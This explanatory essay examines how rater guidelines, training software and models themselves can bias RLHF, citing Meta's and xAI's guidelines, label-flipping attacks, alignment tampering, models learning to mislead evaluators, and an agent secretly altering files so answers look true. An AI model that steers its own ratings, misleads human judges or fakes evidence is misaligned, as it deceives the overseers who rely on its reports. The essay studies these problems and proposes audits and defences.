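A GlobalLogic worker who rated Google's AI told the Guardian that her job was mostly to choose which of two responses better fit the guidelines. She said that raters usually got as little information as possible and did not know how their work would be used, according to the excerpt in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

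Whoever writes the guidelines influences every label, and rater independence makes that influence more reliable. Suppose a guideline favors one company's product, and each rater follows it 80% of the time. With one rater per comparison, 20% of the relevant labels will go against the guideline. With a majority vote of nine independent raters, 2% will, because the majority usually outvotes raters who forget the guideline or object to it.

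The best-documented guidelines of this kind are Meta's. In August 2025, Reuters obtained a document of more than 200 pages setting out which chatbot behaviors staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI. According to the Reuters story, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages on children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The story doesn't show how often raters applied these passages, but all raters who followed them faithfully would have accepted such conversations, even if they worked independently.

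Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi* summarizes a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The onboarding documents also said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. The last rule is reasonable, but someone has to decide which debates it covers, and if xAI's managers decide, hiring more tutors doesn't add an independent judgment on that question.

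If tutors are meant to extend the designers' judgment, these instructions are ordinary management, not capture. But xAI describes Grok as politically neutral, so a user who relied on that description would have reason to object.

xAI does not appear to have publicly answered the report about its tutors. It did respond to complaints about Grok's system prompt, the instructions that the deployed model receives before every conversation. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, reports, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Three months earlier, an xAI engineer had blamed another employee for a prompt that told Grok to ignore sources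 saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Someone who can edit the system prompt doesn't need to influence any raters.

### Published guidelines and outside audits

Publishing such instructions lets outsiders check them. The New York Times used xAI's past system prompts to recreate older versions of Grok and asked them 41 political questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the comparison showed that xAI had systematically adjusted Grok to favor conservative positions, sometimes right after Musk complained. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the tutors' instructions, which xAI's promise did not cover.

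Publicity also led Meta to change its standards. According to *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, from Senator Markey's office, the company used the standards internally and revised them only when Reuters exposed them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called for more openness from AI companies because documents like Meta's are some of the best descriptions of how their systems should behave.

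A developer could still publish one set of guidelines and use another. An outside auditor could test for this by having a separate group of raters label a random sample of comparisons under the published guidelines, then checking whether their labels match the developer's. No one appears to have proposed such an audit for rater guidelines. Testing only the finished model may not be enough. Anthropic describes a test model that exploits biases in reward models and withstands black-box red-teaming, in which testers see only the model's answers. Auditors would probably need access to the guidelines and the labels too.

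They would also need to know who the raters were and which labels the developer threw away. xAI laid off 500 workers, mostly generalist tutors, to focus on specialists in fields such as science and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. There is no sign of a political motive, but the layoffs show how quickly a developer can change whose judgments it collects.

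Discarded labels are even harder for outsiders to notice. Suppose 60 of 100 independent raters prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A has an advantage of log(60/40), or 0.41. If the developer rejects half the votes for A as poor work, 30 votes for A and 40 for B remain. B then has an advantage of log(40/30), or 0.29, although every label left in the dataset is honest.

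### Software that alters the labels

Many developers train models with ready-made software. By January 2025, users had downloaded TRL, an open-source library, more than eight million times. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tested what could happen if such software were malicious. The simulated platform looks for comparisons on a topic the attacker cares about and reverses some of the labels before training the reward model. It leaves projects on other topics alone, so most users would see nothing wrong.

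In the experiment, the user wants to reduce hate speech and the platform works against that goal. The dataset contained 6,192 of Anthropic's comparisons, a quarter of which included hate speech. The table shows how often two small reward models' preferences matched the original labels on test comparisons.

| Hate-speech comparisons reversed | Share of all data | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
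|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

The GPT-2 reward model lost less than one percentage point of overall accuracy even with half of the hate-speech labels reversed. Overall accuracy can hide a much larger loss on the targeted topic. If a quarter of the test comparisons include hate speech, and the attack affects only those, DistilBERT's largest overall loss of 6.7 points would mean a loss of about 27 points on hate speech. A developer who measures accuracy by topic would have a much better chance of noticing the attack.

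Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to tune three sizes of GPT-2 with PPO, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. Reversing 25% of the hate-speech labels was enough to shift the scores noticeably, usually downward, though the pattern varied between models. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and no people evaluated the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much harm the attack would do to a modern chatbot.

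The number of raters doesn't matter here, because the platform can reverse a unanimous label as easily as a single vote. Instead, a developer could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each label when the rater submits it, and store the fingerprints where the training software can't change them. Comparing them with the data that enters training would reveal even one reversed label. Checking the stored dataset isn't enough, since the software could reverse labels in memory and leave the file intact. Checking the platform's own logs isn't enough either, since a malicious platform could falsify them. If the developer can't see the data during training, it could train a second reward model with unrelated software and compare the two models' scores on each topic.

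Numbering the labels as they arrive would also reveal deletions. If the developer is the suspect, raters or an outside auditor would have to keep copies.

### A model that influences its own ratings

The answers that raters compare often come from the model in training. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can bias the reward model even when raters label honestly. Suppose a model's better answers tend to mention a certain brand. Raters choose those answers for their quality, but a preference label doesn't record the reason. The reward model learns to favor both quality and the brand, and training on its scores makes the model mention the brand more often.

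To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to behave this way. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave roughly equal numbers of good answers that used the word "AI" and worse answers that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the team paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. In a survey using human raters, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

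When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings favored the answer with "AI" in 77% of similar pairs. After tuning with PPO or DPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

In the human survey, when only one of the two answers contained "AI", that answer won about 96% of the time. A larger panel would have made this worse by pushing the figure closer to 100%, because the raters were correctly identifying the better answer.

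Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. When they used these models to pick the best of several answers, they still got more answers with the word, because those answers were better. The same selection method amplified nine other biases when it used reward models trained on the tampered comparisons, including sexism, promotion of Tesla, and self-preservation.

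An attacker could use this to capture a model through honest raters, for example by planting the link between quality and bias in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that such a link arises in ordinary training strongly enough to have this effect. The effect was also weaker in models without the built-in link. Tuning two of them with reward models trained on the tampered comparisons raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

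The available defenses have serious drawbacks. Hahm and colleagues' detection method looks for prompts whose answers fall into two distinct groups, one scored higher than the other. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for a normal one, but the team reports a false positive rate of 56%. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but greatly reduced the improvement in quality. Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but also slowed improvement.

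The bias did not grow when answers with and without the word were equally good. A developer who suspects a particular brand could therefore have someone edit it out of the better answers without changing anything else, and ask raters to compare the two versions. This might take only a few raters, but the developer has to know what to look for.

### Answers that persuade everyone

Training on human approval can also reward answers for seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students had 10 minutes to judge each program. RLHF increased the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct.

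In one version of the story task, the reward model came from Chatbot Arena votes. People approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterward. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. About three-quarters of the evaluators made more mistakes than before, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

The jury theorem implies that once most raters are misled, a panel approves wrong answers more often than a single rater does. Suppose nine raters judge each answer independently and every wrong answer is equally convincing. Their majority would approve 42% of wrong answers before training, slightly fewer than a single rater would, and 90% after training.

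However, there is good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF caused the increase. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. At least 86% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

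Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two versions.

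*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team defending the setup as realistic. They argued that common training software also cuts long inputs, and that people with little time can't check a long document either. The first point is a weak defense of a test of whether models learn to mislead, because a model that can't see the evidence can hardly learn to be right. The second point is stronger. In December 2024, Android Authority reported that GlobalLogic no longer let raters of Google's Gemini skip prompts outside their expertise. A rater who doesn't understand the mathematics in an answer may have little to judge it by except how convincing it sounds.

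Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. It is still uncertain how strong the effect is when developers pay raters and give the model enough information to answer correctly.

### Better checks instead of more raters

If raters are wrong because they can't check an answer, it may be better to spend money on making answers easier to check than on a larger panel. The correct answers in the story dataset came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Nine raters with three minutes each cost as much as one rater with 27 minutes, but perhaps only the rater with 27 minutes would have time to find the relevant passage.

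The programming task had a similar problem. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the dataset had about 34 tests per problem. Wen and colleagues then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After this training, some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. More evaluators would probably have written more simple tests, but a tool that generates unusual inputs could find different errors.

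Using verified answers in training may also remove some of the incentive to mislead. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Having experts verify every answer would be too expensive, but they could check a random sample before and after training. With 250 questions each time, they could detect a 14-point rise in approval without any rise in correctness, but a 6-point rise could be chance.

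AI tools can help raters by criticizing an answer, breaking a task into smaller parts, or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors. If all raters use the same AI critic, they all depend on whoever controls it, just as they would if they copied one chatbot. Checking answers against original documents or with software tests carries less of this risk.

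Raters who judge AI agents also need to see what the agents did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* discusses training in which a model gives a desirable answer and secretly changes a file to make the answer appear true. A single rater with a record of the changed files could catch this, but a panel of any size that sees only the answer could not.
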